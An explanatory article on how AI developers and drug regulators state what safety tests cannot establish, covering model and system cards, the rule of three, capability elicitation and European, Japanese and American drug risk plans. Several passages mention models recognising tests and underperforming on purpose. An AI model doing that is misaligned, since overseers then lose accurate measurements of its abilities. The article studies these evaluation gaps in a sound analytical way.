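# Limitation statements in AI safety reports: how developers and regulators disclose what safety tests cannot establish

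## What is a limitation statement, and where does it appear?

A limitation statement is a passage in a safety document where the author states what the evidence for a safety claim does not cover or cannot show. Drug companies have long written them, often because regulators require it. AI developers now also write them in the documents they publish with new models, but they agree much less than drug companies do about what the statements should include.

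### From a test to a claim

Suppose a company sells a homework chatbot for school pupils and wants to know whether it will explain how to make poisons. Staff write 2,000 requests in English and send each one as a single message. They read the answers and find no usable instructions. The company then announces that the chatbot does not give dangerous instructions.

The test is the 2,000 messages, the result is a count of zero, and the claim is the announcement. The claim is much broader than the result because it covers every message any pupil will ever send, in any language, after a conversation of any length, and to any later version of the assistant. To get from the result to the claim, the company has to assume, among other things, that its staff write the way pupils do and that the assistant behaves the same on the fortieth message as on the first. Some of these assumptions may be reasonable.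 In a limitation statement, the company names the assumptions it has not checked.

Developers also use the word "limitations" for a product's known defects, and AI documents often mix these with limitation statements under one heading. "The assistant sometimes invents historical dates" describes a defect that somebody found, while "We checked its history answers only in English" describes the evidence. A buyer wants to know both, but only the second is a limitation statement.

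### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card, a document describing an AI model's intended uses, test results and limits, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They were thinking mainly of programs that sort images or texts into categories, which developers released with little information on how well they worked and for whom. They wanted developers to write a card of one or two pages for each model. The intended readers ranged from engineers choosing between models to policymakers and the people affected by a model's decisions.

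The template has nine sections, three of which can contain limitation statements. Under "Factors", the developer lists every factor that might affect performance, then the factors it measured, and explains any difference between the lists. Under "Ethical Considerations", it notes risks it considered but could not determine. Under "Caveats and Recommendations", it names relevant groups missing from the test data.

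Mitchell and colleagues filled in a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. They listed gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that might matter, but measured only gender and age because no public set of smiling faces had labels for the rest. Their one-sentence caveat is a complete limitation statement because it covers both what is missing and why a reader should care. They wrote that the evaluation "does not capture race or skin type" and that earlier research had reported errors falling unequally by race and skin type.

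### System cards and risk reports

One model can be used in many products. Meta, which published early system cards in February 2022, gave the example of an image classifier that might help to flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, described a system card as a disclosure about how an entire AI system, often several models working together, performs a task. The difference mattered in one case the agency found, where Google had published a card with known limitations for its model PaLM 2 but nothing for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it.

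In practice, a system card is a longer document that describes a model as deployed, including its safety tests and safeguards. The developer writes it, and its natural readers are business customers and outside researchers. It can cover things a model card cannot, such as the filters around a model or the tools the model may use. Companies use the term loosely, and *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, from the newsletter tairc, contrasts two examples. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 described a product in which a router sends each request to either a faster model or a slower one that reasons at length. Anthropic uses the term for documents on a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it.

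A risk report is a developer's argument that the risk of serious harm from one or more models is acceptable. Its readers are mostly specialists, including regulators. Unlike a card, which can just list results, a risk report has to reach a conclusion, so the developer also needs to state the assumptions behind it. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, written under the company's Frontier Safety Framework (its policy on severe risks), estimates how much harm various misuse scenarios could cause and calls the estimates "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data".

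### From two pages to 217

The documents have grown a great deal since the smile detector, though not steadily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google repeated earlier promises to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Yet Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card. The following month, Google DeepMind promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish one detailed technical report for each model family, with shorter cards in between. By November 2025, Google was publishing a separate report on severe risks alongside the card.

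The safety information for Gemini 4 Argon is split between a short model card and a much longer safety and security report. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October that Google was opening the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents in his newsletter thezvi, says the model card is 14 pages long and the report is 217.

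By his account, the card's list of limitations consists of the general limitations of frontier models, "such as hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), along with occasional slowdowns and timeouts and a warning that the model's knowledge may be older in some domains. These are all defects of the product rather than limits of the tests. The closest the card comes to a limitation statement is in its summary of the frontier safety assessment, where Google writes that it cannot rule out certain dangerous capabilities.

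Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card gives nearly the same list and refers the reader to the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card for more. That card also gives much the same list and refers the reader to the 3.5 card. For Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings, Google DeepMind (2026) wrote a one-sentence "Known Limitations" section, which also refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model.

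The long report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is organised differently. Its contents list has headings for elicitation (the effort made in a test to bring out a model's best performance), independent external testing, and "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". About three pages cover the "key assumptions" behind the company's assessment of whether people could lose control of its models. These are the natural places for limitation statements.

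There is a case for publishing both a card and a full report. NTIA recommended disclosures at several levels of depth so that ordinary users and research specialists could each find a suitable one, and few chatbot users want to read 217 pages. But a reader who opens only the card may think that hallucinations and timeouts are the only open questions about Argon. The full report may not satisfy specialists either. Mowshowitz complained in thezvi that it often gave him scores with no way to tell what they meant.

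### What tests leave out

Most gaps a developer might state concern duration, subgroups, conditions of use, doubtful measurements, or failure modes nobody has thought of.

The simplest limitation is duration, because use continues after a test ends. In the Gemini 3.6 Flash card, Google recommends the model for "multi-week enterprise processes". If a developer's longest test of such a model ran for an afternoon, any claim about the remaining weeks would be extrapolation. So would a claim about how a chatbot behaves with someone who talks to it every evening for a year, if the tests were similarly short.

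A subgroup is a part of the population, such as children or speakers of one language, for whom results may differ from the average. The average can be good even when results for a small subgroup are bad. Mitchell and colleagues note that car makers' crash tests had no dummies with typical female characteristics until researchers discovered that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Their own smile detector wrongly detected smiles on older men much more often than on other groups. They could find this only because their data had labels for age and gender. It had no labels for skin type, so they could not measure how results differed by skin type.

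Conditions of use cover every difference in setting between the test and real life. For a face detector, this might be poor light or humid air. For a chatbot, it is more likely to be the connected tools or the version. xAI states in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint", meaning a copy of the model saved shortly before the finished one. The difference may be trivial, but the evaluations did not test the exact model that the public uses.

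Sometimes the developer ran the right test on the right people, but the result itself may be inaccurate. Testers who put too little effort into elicitation will underestimate the model's ability. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Doubtful measurement is harder to state than a missing subgroup, because the developer must explain why a result it already has might not mean what it seems to mean.

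The remaining failures are ones nobody has imagined, so nobody can write a test for them. Google Cloud warns in its documentation for business customers that with systems this versatile "it can be difficult to predict exactly what kinds of unintended or unforeseen outputs" will occur. A developer cannot list these failures, but it can describe how it searched for them by reporting how many outsiders tried to break the model, for how long, and with what restrictions.

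A gap that users discover only after release can later become one that developers know to disclose. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and others then showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. By the time Mitchell and colleagues wrote their sample card, skin type was a known subgroup, so they could name it as missing.

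### Ruled out, not found, cannot rule out, not tested

Developers describe safety test results in a few phrases that sound alike but mean very different things. The homework assistant example can illustrate them.

| Wording | What the developer has done | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | Tested, and argued that the results exclude the danger | "With its refusals switched off and chemists writing the prompts, the assistant still failed at the basic steps. We conclude that it cannot give useful help." |
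| Not found | Looked, and seen nothing | "In 2,000 requests we found no usable instructions." |
| Cannot rule out | Tested, and got results that leave the danger open | "The assistant refused every request, but it solved most of our chemistry problems. We cannot rule out that a persistent user would get useful help." |
| Not tested | Not looked | "We sent no requests in Portuguese." |

A rule-out claim is a claim that test results show a model lacks a dangerous capability. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not cross the company's first capability threshold for autonomy. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. For Argon, by contrast, the company wrote that it could not rule out that the model would approach several thresholds without safeguards.

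A result of "not found" is only as strong as the search behind it. Readers easily take it to mean "ruled out", and press releases present it that way too. Ruling out a danger requires a further argument that the test would have detected the danger if it had been there.

"Cannot rule out" usually means that the developer tested the model and the results were too close to the threshold to dismiss the risk. It can also mean that the test was too weak to settle the question, and careful readers will want to know which happened. Some readers mistake the phrase for a confession that the model is dangerous, and others for an admission that nobody tested it.

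Often there is no limitation statement at all, and this is the hardest case to interpret. The model card that Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked key safety results. The AI governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that this suggested Google had not finished its testing, but that it might equally have finished and decided to withhold the results until the model's full release. A year earlier, NTIA had described the same difficulty of distinguishing "obfuscation from unknowns". A developer may have good reasons to withhold a result, for instance when the details would help an attacker. The remedy that tairc proposes takes little effort. The developer would name the category of information withheld, give the reason, state who may see it, and clearly separate it from tests that nobody ran.

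### A generic sentence and a specific one

The company with the homework assistant now has to write the limitations section of its model card. It could write this:

> The assistant may produce harmful content.

Or it could write this:

> We sent the assistant 2,000 requests in English for instructions on making poisons, each in a single message. We found no usable instructions in the answers. Adult staff wrote all the requests. We did not test other languages, conversations of more than one message, or requests written by children. We tested the version of 3 May, which we have since updated.

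The generic sentence is true of every chatbot on the market. The company could have written it before running any tests, and no result would have changed it. Many developers write even less. Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that limitations are among the parts of a model card that developers most often leave empty.

A headteacher in Lisbon whose twelve-year-old pupils write in Portuguese can see from the longer version that the company has no evidence about pupils like hers. She can ask for some, have a teacher try a few hundred requests, or limit the assistant to older classes. She can also ask a year later whether the company has tested what it said it had not, which may be partly why companies like the short version.

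## Why can a clean test result not establish that a product is safe?

Suppose the homework assistant would give usable poison instructions once in every 1,000 requests, and the company sent it 2,000 requests without getting any such instructions. At this failure rate, about one such test in seven finds no failures by chance. A clean result does put an upper limit on how often the product fails, and anyone can calculate it by hand. But the limit applies only to the people, the length of use and the kinds of failure that the test covered.

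### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single trial goes wrong, where a trial might be one patient taking a drug or one request to a chatbot. The chance that the trial goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean run became surprising, and by convention they draw the line at a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

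Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials show no event, the 95% upper limit on the event's rate is about 3 divided by n. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 sets of n trials would show no event. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6 divided by n.

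Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They collected well-known studies of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the study. The smallest study had the highest limit because it provided much less evidence of safety, not because its surgeons were necessarily more dangerous.

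Drug trials are often larger, but they can still easily miss rare side effects. Lexchin (2023), in *Quality and quantity of data used by Health Canada*, examined the pivotal trials (the main trials behind an approval) for new drugs approved in Canada from September 2012 to March 2022. The median trial enrolled 457 patients. If none of them has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its rate is 3/457, or about 1 in 152. A side effect that occurs in 1 patient in 1,000 has a 63% chance of not appearing in a trial of this size.

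The limit of 1 in 152 assumes that all 457 patients in a single trial took the new drug, but about three-quarters of the trials had a comparison group, whose members took a placebo or another treatment. If only half of the 457 took the new drug, the limit is about 1 in 76. However, the median drug had two pivotal trials, and regulators can combine the evidence. For orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, the median trial had only 170 patients.

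The rule also assumes that the event would not happen without the drug, as Lexchin (2025) notes in *Risk management plans and drug safety in Canada*. If the event would happen anyway, as heart attacks do in any large group of older patients, researchers have to compare the rates in two groups and may need many more patients to detect a small increase.

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. If testers read 1,000 answers and find all of them harmless, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.3%. If the chatbot receives a million similar requests a day, the test is compatible with up to 3,000 harmful answers every day. The true number may well be zero, but the company would need about three million harmless answers, with no harmful ones, to bring the limit down to one a day.

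In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the probability that each request will lead to a bad answer, even when this is tiny, instead of recording only whether it did. The highest probabilities in a sample grew predictably with the number of requests, which let the researchers forecast bad behaviour for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. However, the tester still has to choose which behaviour to look for.

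### Who sends the requests

The rule of three requires independent trials drawn from real use, and AI tests often meet neither condition. If the 1,000 clean answers came from 20 questions asked 50 times each, and the assistant's behaviour depends mostly on the question, the test is closer to 20 trials than 1,000. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.3% to about 14%. Trials also lose independence if the developer repairs the assistant whenever it fails and repeats the same 1,000 requests until every answer is harmless. The final clean result may show only that the repairs worked on those requests.

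Testers can correct for some differences between the test and real use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does this by weighting test results. If chemistry questions make up 10% of a test but 40% of real use, each failure on a chemistry question counts four times. But the tester has to know both percentages, and a company that has not released its product can only guess the percentage in real use.

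Adversarial users make the problem much worse because they choose their requests after seeing what works. Suppose that one wording in ten million gets past the assistant's refusals. A random test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss it, and with a million ordinary requests a day, somebody would stumble on it about once every ten days. But suppose a pupil finds the wording after a weekend of trying variations and posts it online, and 5,000 people paste it in the next day. The assistant fails all 5,000 times, which exceeds the upper limit of 3,000 harmful answers calculated from the test. That limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and these users chose a request already known to work.

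Developers can hire people to attack the product before release. This better tests what attackers might do, but it doesn't give a simple upper limit on the failure rate, such as 3/n. If ten experts spend a week attacking the product and find nothing, the strength of that result depends on their skill and persistence, and a real attacker may have more of both.

### How long the test lasted

A trial with many patients can still miss a slow harm. Suppose one trial gives a drug to 1,200 patients for a month and another gives it to 100 patients for a year. Both add up to 100 patient-years, and the larger trial sets a much tighter limit on the rate of side effects that start within weeks. But if the drug damages the liver only after nine months, none of the 1,200 patients could have shown it, so the effective sample size for that harm is zero and the rule of three gives no limit on its rate.

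Drug regulators agreed on a compromise through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns the technical requirements for medicines in Europe, the United States, Japan and elsewhere. Its guideline E1 covers drugs that patients will take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), the European Medicines Agency's text of the guideline, sets out roughly how many people should have taken such a drug in trials. The agency's web page, *ICH E1 Population exposure*, still lists this text as current.

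| Time on the drug | Number of people | Upper limit if nobody has the event |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, including short trials | About 1,500 | 0.2% |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1% to 0.5% |
| One year | 100 | 3% |

The guideline gives the 3% limit, and the other limits follow from the same rule. Only 100 of the 1,500 patients took the drug for a full year, so the evidence about a year of use is 15 times weaker than the total suggests. If a million people later took the drug for a year, 30,000 serious reactions would be consistent with seeing none in those 100 patients.

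The regulators put most of the long-term patients into the six-month group because the available information suggested that most side effects first appear within a few months. They admitted that the number of patients to follow for a year was "to a large extent a judgement". They asked for more people or longer trials where animal studies or similar drugs suggested that harm might appear late, and said that more might be needed where the benefit was small. They did not expect trials to characterise side effects that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. Such gaps can later appear among a drug's "missing information", the regulators' term for safety knowledge still lacking at approval.

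Totals can mislead in the same way with software. If 10,000 people each talk to a chatbot for an hour, the developer has more than a year of conversation to study, but no evidence about a person who has talked to the chatbot for a year.

### Thirty people in a trial of 1,000

Suppose 1,000 people take a new drug, 30 of them are over 80, and nobody has a serious reaction. The upper limit on the rate of serious reactions is 0.3% for the whole trial, but 3/30, or 10%, for people over 80. A trial of only those 30 people would have given the same 10% limit, because the other 970 patients were younger. The two limits are consistent, because if one in ten of the patients over 80 had a serious reaction and nobody else did, the overall rate would be 0.3%.

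Doctors may have good biological reasons to expect older patients to respond much as younger ones do. The 970 younger patients are then relevant, but only because of an assumption that the trial barely tested. Combining risk factors also shrinks the group quickly. If four of the 30 older patients also have kidney disease, the upper limit on the risk for patients like them is above 50%.

To do this calculation, a reader needs to know how many members of the subgroup took part. Lexchin found that Health Canada's public summaries gave the patients' ages for only 36% of pivotal trials and the split between men and women for 24%. Both figures were higher for drugs approved from 2019 onwards, but still below 50%.

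The headteacher in Lisbon would have the same difficulty with a homework assistant. If a developer reported 1,000 harmless answers, 30 of them in Portuguese, her upper limit on the rate of harmful answers in Portuguese would be 10%. Without the number of Portuguese answers, she could not calculate a limit.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The rule of three works for failures that the tester knows to count. For failures of unknown kinds, testers can use an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), by Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, traces the estimate to Good's work with Alan Turing on breaking codes at Bletchley Park.

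Suppose testers have recorded 200 failures of a coding assistant and sorted them by type. Some types, such as running the wrong command, came up dozens of times, while 30 types came up once. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of types seen once by the number of recorded failures. Here it is 30/200, so about 15% of further failures found the same way will be of new types.

If any one of the 200 records had arrived last, it would have been a new type only when no other record shared its type. That is true of 30 records, so the next failure should be a new type about 15% of the time.

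The 15% is a share of failures, so the testers also need to know how many sessions they observed to estimate the chance that the next session brings a new type of failure. If the 200 failures came from 200 different sessions out of 10,000, that chance is about 30/10,000, or 0.3%.

Both figures are best guesses, and the true values could be higher. Li and colleagues worked out an upper limit on the chance per session that a developer can check after every session to decide when to stop testing. An ordinary 95% limit holds only if the number of sessions is fixed in advance. A developer who checks it every day and stops on the first good day will sometimes stop because of a lucky result.

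Li and colleagues tried their method on records of about 5,000 ordinary sessions in which programmers worked with AI coding agents. A language model judged which sessions contained failures, and the researchers grouped these failures into 538 types. They then repeatedly drew sessions at random to simulate testing a new product. At first, the chance that the next session would show a new type of failure was around 15%, and it fell slowly. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify with 95% confidence that this chance was below 10%. A developer would presumably want it to be much lower before releasing a product.

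The estimate depends on how the testers sort the failures. If they treat every deleted file as a separate type, almost everything will look new, but if they use three broad categories, they will soon have seen them all. The estimate will also be too low if reviewers miss a failure, such as a subtle security hole, because it will never be recorded among the 200. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the approach to situations that have come up too few times for a machine-learning system to handle reliably, as well as those that have never come up.

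A more serious gap, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method ignores how much damage a failure does. Misspelling a comment and wiping a company's customer records each count as one type of failure. A failure that happens once in a billion sessions has almost no effect on the estimate, even if it would be catastrophic. No sampling method can put an upper bound on the expected harm from such failures if a single one could do unlimited harm.

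### Why capability tests give lower bounds

Developers test for dangerous capabilities to learn what a model could do for a determined and skilful user, but the result also depends on how well the testers use the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that such tests can therefore establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds.

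If a model breaks into a test computer, the testers know it can do at least that. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's full ability. More trials do not solve this problem. If the model fails 1,000 times with a poor set of tools, the rule of three gives a low upper limit on its success rate with those tools, but its success rate with a better set may be much higher.

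In a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of programming error that attackers use to take over software. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies it with tools and lets it work in steps. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The original 5% score was therefore far below what the model could do.

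A model may also gain a skill it lacks from material that the user provides. *Limitations*, a section of an online textbook from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in France, gives the example of Kalamang, a New Guinea language with very few speakers. Kalamang was probably not in the training data for Google's Gemini model, but Gemini could translate from it when researchers put a grammar book and a dictionary into the prompt. A test without the books would have correctly found that Gemini did not know Kalamang, but it would not have shown what a user with the books could do.

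Even a lower bound applies only to the kind of task in the test. A model that correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably get about 60% of similar questions right. Real attacks are a different kind of task, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that the model's performance on them could be significantly higher.

### How far better elicitation helps

More thorough testing is a fairly good answer when the risk is misuse by people. Testers only have to find what an attacker could find, not everything a model could ever do, and a developer can give them advantages that an attacker lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training or a copy trained specifically for the dangerous task. If a homework assistant still fails at the basic steps with its refusals switched off and chemists writing the prompts, a teenager will probably not do better.

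Testers can be less confident of outdoing a government laboratory with a large budget and a year to spend, because outsiders don't know how skilled such laboratories are. Testers also lose their advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), since attackers can then retrain it too. Barnett and Thiergart accepted that testers could in principle outdo attackers, but in 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing tests were missing important threats or underestimating what models could do.

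Better elicitation helps much less with the risk that a model will cause harm on its own initiative, because the model could use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out. It might also perform badly on purpose if it recognised the test (evaluation awareness). Extra training can counter this deliberate underperformance where people can supply examples of the task done well, as they can for known security flaws but not for attacks that no human has thought of.

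Barnett and Thiergart may slightly overstate the point when they write that a failed test is not strong evidence of inability. The GPT-4 Turbo result came from a period when models depended heavily on the tools around them. They suggest elicitation may get easier as developers train models to carry out long tasks unaided, though they call this very uncertain. If several skilled teams try different methods and the model keeps failing at easy steps, it is more likely to lack the ability. But nobody can express the remaining doubt as 3/n, because the testers did not draw their methods at random from all the methods people will ever invent.

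When the British and American AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they called their findings preliminary, citing limited time and resources. That warning is fair, but it gives readers little help in judging what the tests might have missed. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that development should stop if developers cannot do so. If a model failed to complete a hacking task, for example, the developer would have to state which tools the testers tried and how long they spent, and explain why an attacker with more time would not succeed.

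## How do drug regulators make companies state what is not known?

Drug regulators already require something close to the declaration that Barnett and Thiergart want from AI developers. A company seeking approval for a new medicine in the European Union or Japan must submit a risk management plan that lists the drug's known risks, suspected risks and missing information, with the action planned for each. In the United States, regulators also dictate some of the sentences on the drug's label. These rules make companies name gaps in what is known, but there is much less evidence that companies then fill them.

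### Three categories and an action for each entry

Suppose a company has tested a new arthritis tablet on 1,500 people. A few developed liver damage, and the trials left little doubt that the tablet caused it. Nobody developed lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, but an older drug that works the same way has caused it. The company excluded people with severe kidney disease from its trials, although the kidneys remove most of the drug from the body.

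Liver damage is an important identified risk, because the company has good evidence that the tablet causes it and the harm could change the balance between benefit and risk. Lymphoma is an important potential risk, because there is a scientific reason to suspect the tablet but not enough evidence that it is a cause. Use in severe kidney disease is missing information, because the drug might build up in these patients and nobody knows whether it would harm them. Regulators call the entries in all three categories "safety concerns".

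| Safety concern | Category | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Liver damage | Important identified risk | Tell doctors to test liver function every month, and study which patients are most at risk |
| Lymphoma | Important potential risk | Follow several thousand patients for ten years and compare them with patients on other drugs |
| Use in severe kidney disease | Missing information | Give the tablet to a small group of these patients under close supervision |

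The actions are of two kinds, pharmacovigilance and risk minimisation. Pharmacovigilance means finding out more about a drug's safety. Every company has to collect reports of side effects from doctors and patients, which regulators call routine pharmacovigilance. Anything beyond that, such as a new study, is called additional pharmacovigilance. Risk minimisation ranges from a warning on the label to training for doctors or limits on who may prescribe the drug. If the missing information is about kidney patients, a warning may keep them from taking the tablet, but only further data can show whether it would harm them.

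A European risk management plan has seven parts. In the second, the company describes how many people took the drug in trials and which populations the trials did not study, and then summarises the safety concerns. The company therefore has to write down whom it left out before it decides which omissions count as missing information. The third part contains the planned safety studies, and the fifth contains the measures to reduce risk.

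### From guideline E2E to Europe and Japan

The three categories come from guideline E2E, which the International Council for Harmonisation published in 2004. The same body settled on 1,500 people as a reasonable number for trials of long-term medicines. *Important missing information in Japan's risk management plans* (Kameyama, Ide and Maeda, 2026) lists the guideline's candidates for missing information: children, older people, pregnant or breastfeeding women, patients with other illnesses such as liver or kidney disease, patients whose disease is more or less severe than in the trials, people with relevant genetic variants, and people of other racial or ethnic origins.

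The European Union applied these ideas in its guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices. Module V, which covers risk management plans, first took effect in July 2012. The European definition of missing information includes expected patterns of use, such as taking a drug for many years, as well as groups of patients.

Japan's health ministry issued a guideline in 2012 and applied it to new drugs submitted from April 2013. The guideline defines important missing information as information that matters for predicting the drug's safety once it is on sale, but on which the company lacks sufficient data when it writes the plan. The ministry's only examples are groups of patients. Japanese companies have so far had to prepare a plan as a condition of approval, and a 2025 amendment will make preparing one a direct legal duty.

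### How Europe shortened the list

In March 2017, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted a second revision of its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module V*, which narrowed all three categories of safety concern. A lack of data about a population alone no longer makes that population a safety concern. The company also needs a scientific reason to think the drug's safety might be different in that population.

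Esslinger, Quinn and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Management Plans*, describe how the drug company Janssen, where they worked, turned the new text into a series of questions for its staff. A gap counts as missing information only if it meets three conditions:

- The gap concerns patients or uses within the approved use of the drug.
- There is a scientific reason to suspect a different safety profile.
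- The company does not know enough to tell whether there is a difference that matters to patients.

The arthritis tablet meets these conditions for severe kidney disease because the kidneys remove it from the body. If the liver broke down nearly all of it instead, the company could leave kidney disease off the list, even if no one with the disease had ever taken the tablet.

Under the revision, companies may also remove an entry once they have enough data, or once they can no longer reasonably expect any feasible study to provide it. EMA advises them to review the list when they renew the drug's authorisation after five years, and again about eight or nine years after approval, when makers of generic copies start to apply.

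Janssen reassessed its plans for 22 products between March 2018 and March 2020. The median number of safety concerns per plan fell from 18.5 to 3.5, and the median reduction in missing information was 75%. Some of the reduction came from merging similar entries or moving them to another category, and some from learning more about the drugs. But the reductions were similar for products less than five years old and those more than 15 years old, which suggests that the new definitions caused much of the change. Esslinger and colleagues report that missing information was often removed because it no longer met the definition.

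### Is the shorter list better?

There is a good case for keeping the list short. A company cannot run a useful study of every group its trials left out, and some of these studies would expose frail patients to a drug for little reason. Long lists also let companies appear careful without committing to anything. Esslinger and colleagues describe the old plan as a "safety haven", with an all-inclusive list that nobody could act on. A regulator can more easily check whether a company has kept its promises when the list has three or four entries, each with a study attached.

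Companies also have a financial interest in short lists, because each entry may oblige them to pay for a study. When EMA consulted on the draft, it asked whether companies should write a focused list or one that fully matched their regular safety reports. EMA's *Comments received from public consultation on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module V* (2017) shows that AESGP, the trade association for non-prescription medicines, and AEFI, which represents pharmacists in Spanish industry, preferred the focused list. The companies' financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and European regulators accepted most of the changes Janssen later proposed.

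A more serious problem is that there may not yet be a scientific reason to expect a difference in a group that nobody has studied. Before Joy Buolamwini and others showed that face recognition made more errors on darker-skinned women, a developer could have said honestly that it had no reason to expect such a difference. Under a rule like the European one, it could then have left skin type off its list.

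The rule about feasible studies also lets companies remove gaps that nobody has filled. One of Janssen's examples is a drug for a condition that mainly affects young people. The company removed "use in the elderly" from the missing information because too few older patients took the drug for anyone to learn much about them. This makes sense if the list is a plan of work, but a doctor treating a 78-year-old with the condition still doesn't know whether the drug is safe at that age. Janssen also removed "long-term safety" from a list after collecting enough data to confirm it. A reader who sees only the new lists cannot tell which of these two gaps the company filled.

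The requirement that a gap fall within the drug's approved use creates a similar problem for children. The company removed "use in pediatric patients" for products not approved for children, although doctors sometimes prescribe such products to them. The company can still list a particular harm it expects from this off-label use as a potential risk, but it can't list a lack of data about children as one.

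However, the plan still contains information about the omitted gaps. EMA requires a section on the populations that trials did not study, another on risks the company considered but did not think important enough to list, and an annex that summarises changes over time. A patient specialist can use these to reconstruct most of the longer list. The shorter list is therefore reasonable for deciding what a company should study next, as long as readers don't mistake it for a complete account of what is unknown.

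EMA may change the rules again. Bahri (November 2025) said in *Update on the EU-Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)* that the agency planned to release a new revision of Module V for consultation in the second quarter of 2026. In late August 2026, EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page listed no document under consultation.

### Fixed sentences on American labels

In the United States, a company has less freedom to decide which gaps to mention on the label. The federal rules on prescription drug labels (title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 201.57) provide wording for common gaps. If a company has not shown that a drug is safe and effective in children of any age, the label normally has to state that safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients "have not been established". If the evidence is missing only for younger children, the company has to give the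 age below which it is missing. This applies even if the company has no scientific reason to expect children to react differently.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has standard statements about patients aged 65 and over, and which one a company uses depends on its trials. If too few of these patients took part to show whether they respond differently from younger people, the company has to say so. If enough took part and no difference appeared, it gives the percentages of participants who were at least 65 and at least 75, and adds that greater sensitivity in some older individuals "cannot be ruled out". A company can propose different wording, or ask to leave a statement out, if it can persuade the FDA that the standard text doesn't fit.

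The percentages make this wording much more useful. Suppose 1,500 people took the arthritis tablet and, according to the label, 4% of them were 75 or older. A doctor can work out that this was 60 people. If none of them had a given reaction, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% for the rate of that reaction in patients of that age.

The wording on trial conditions is less informative for a doctor. Under the regulation, a company must introduce its list of side effects with the information needed to interpret it, such as how many people took the drug and for how long. FDA guidance also supplies a standard warning that trials take place under widely varying conditions, so the rates of side effects may differ from those in practice and cannot be compared directly with the rates in another drug's trials. This warning is accurate and useful the first time a doctor reads it, but it applies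 to every drug, like the homework company's warning that its assistant "may produce harmful content", and experienced doctors have presumably learned to skip it.

European regulators also publish their own account of uncertainty. For each drug that goes through the EU's central approval procedure, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes an assessment report in which its experts weigh benefits against risks. The report has separate headings for uncertainties about favourable and unfavourable effects, and a table of the main effects has a column for the strength of the evidence. In the report, assessors can point out a weakness that the company would rather not mention and explain why the drug was approved anyway.

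### What Japanese companies list as missing

Kameyama and colleagues counted the missing information in Japanese plans about ten years after the system began. Of the 637 plans public in May 2023, they excluded 307 that companies had revised or the regulator had removed by the following May, because they could no longer confirm the earlier content. This left 330 plans. The excluded plans were broadly similar to those kept, though slightly more of them were recent or concerned cancer drugs.

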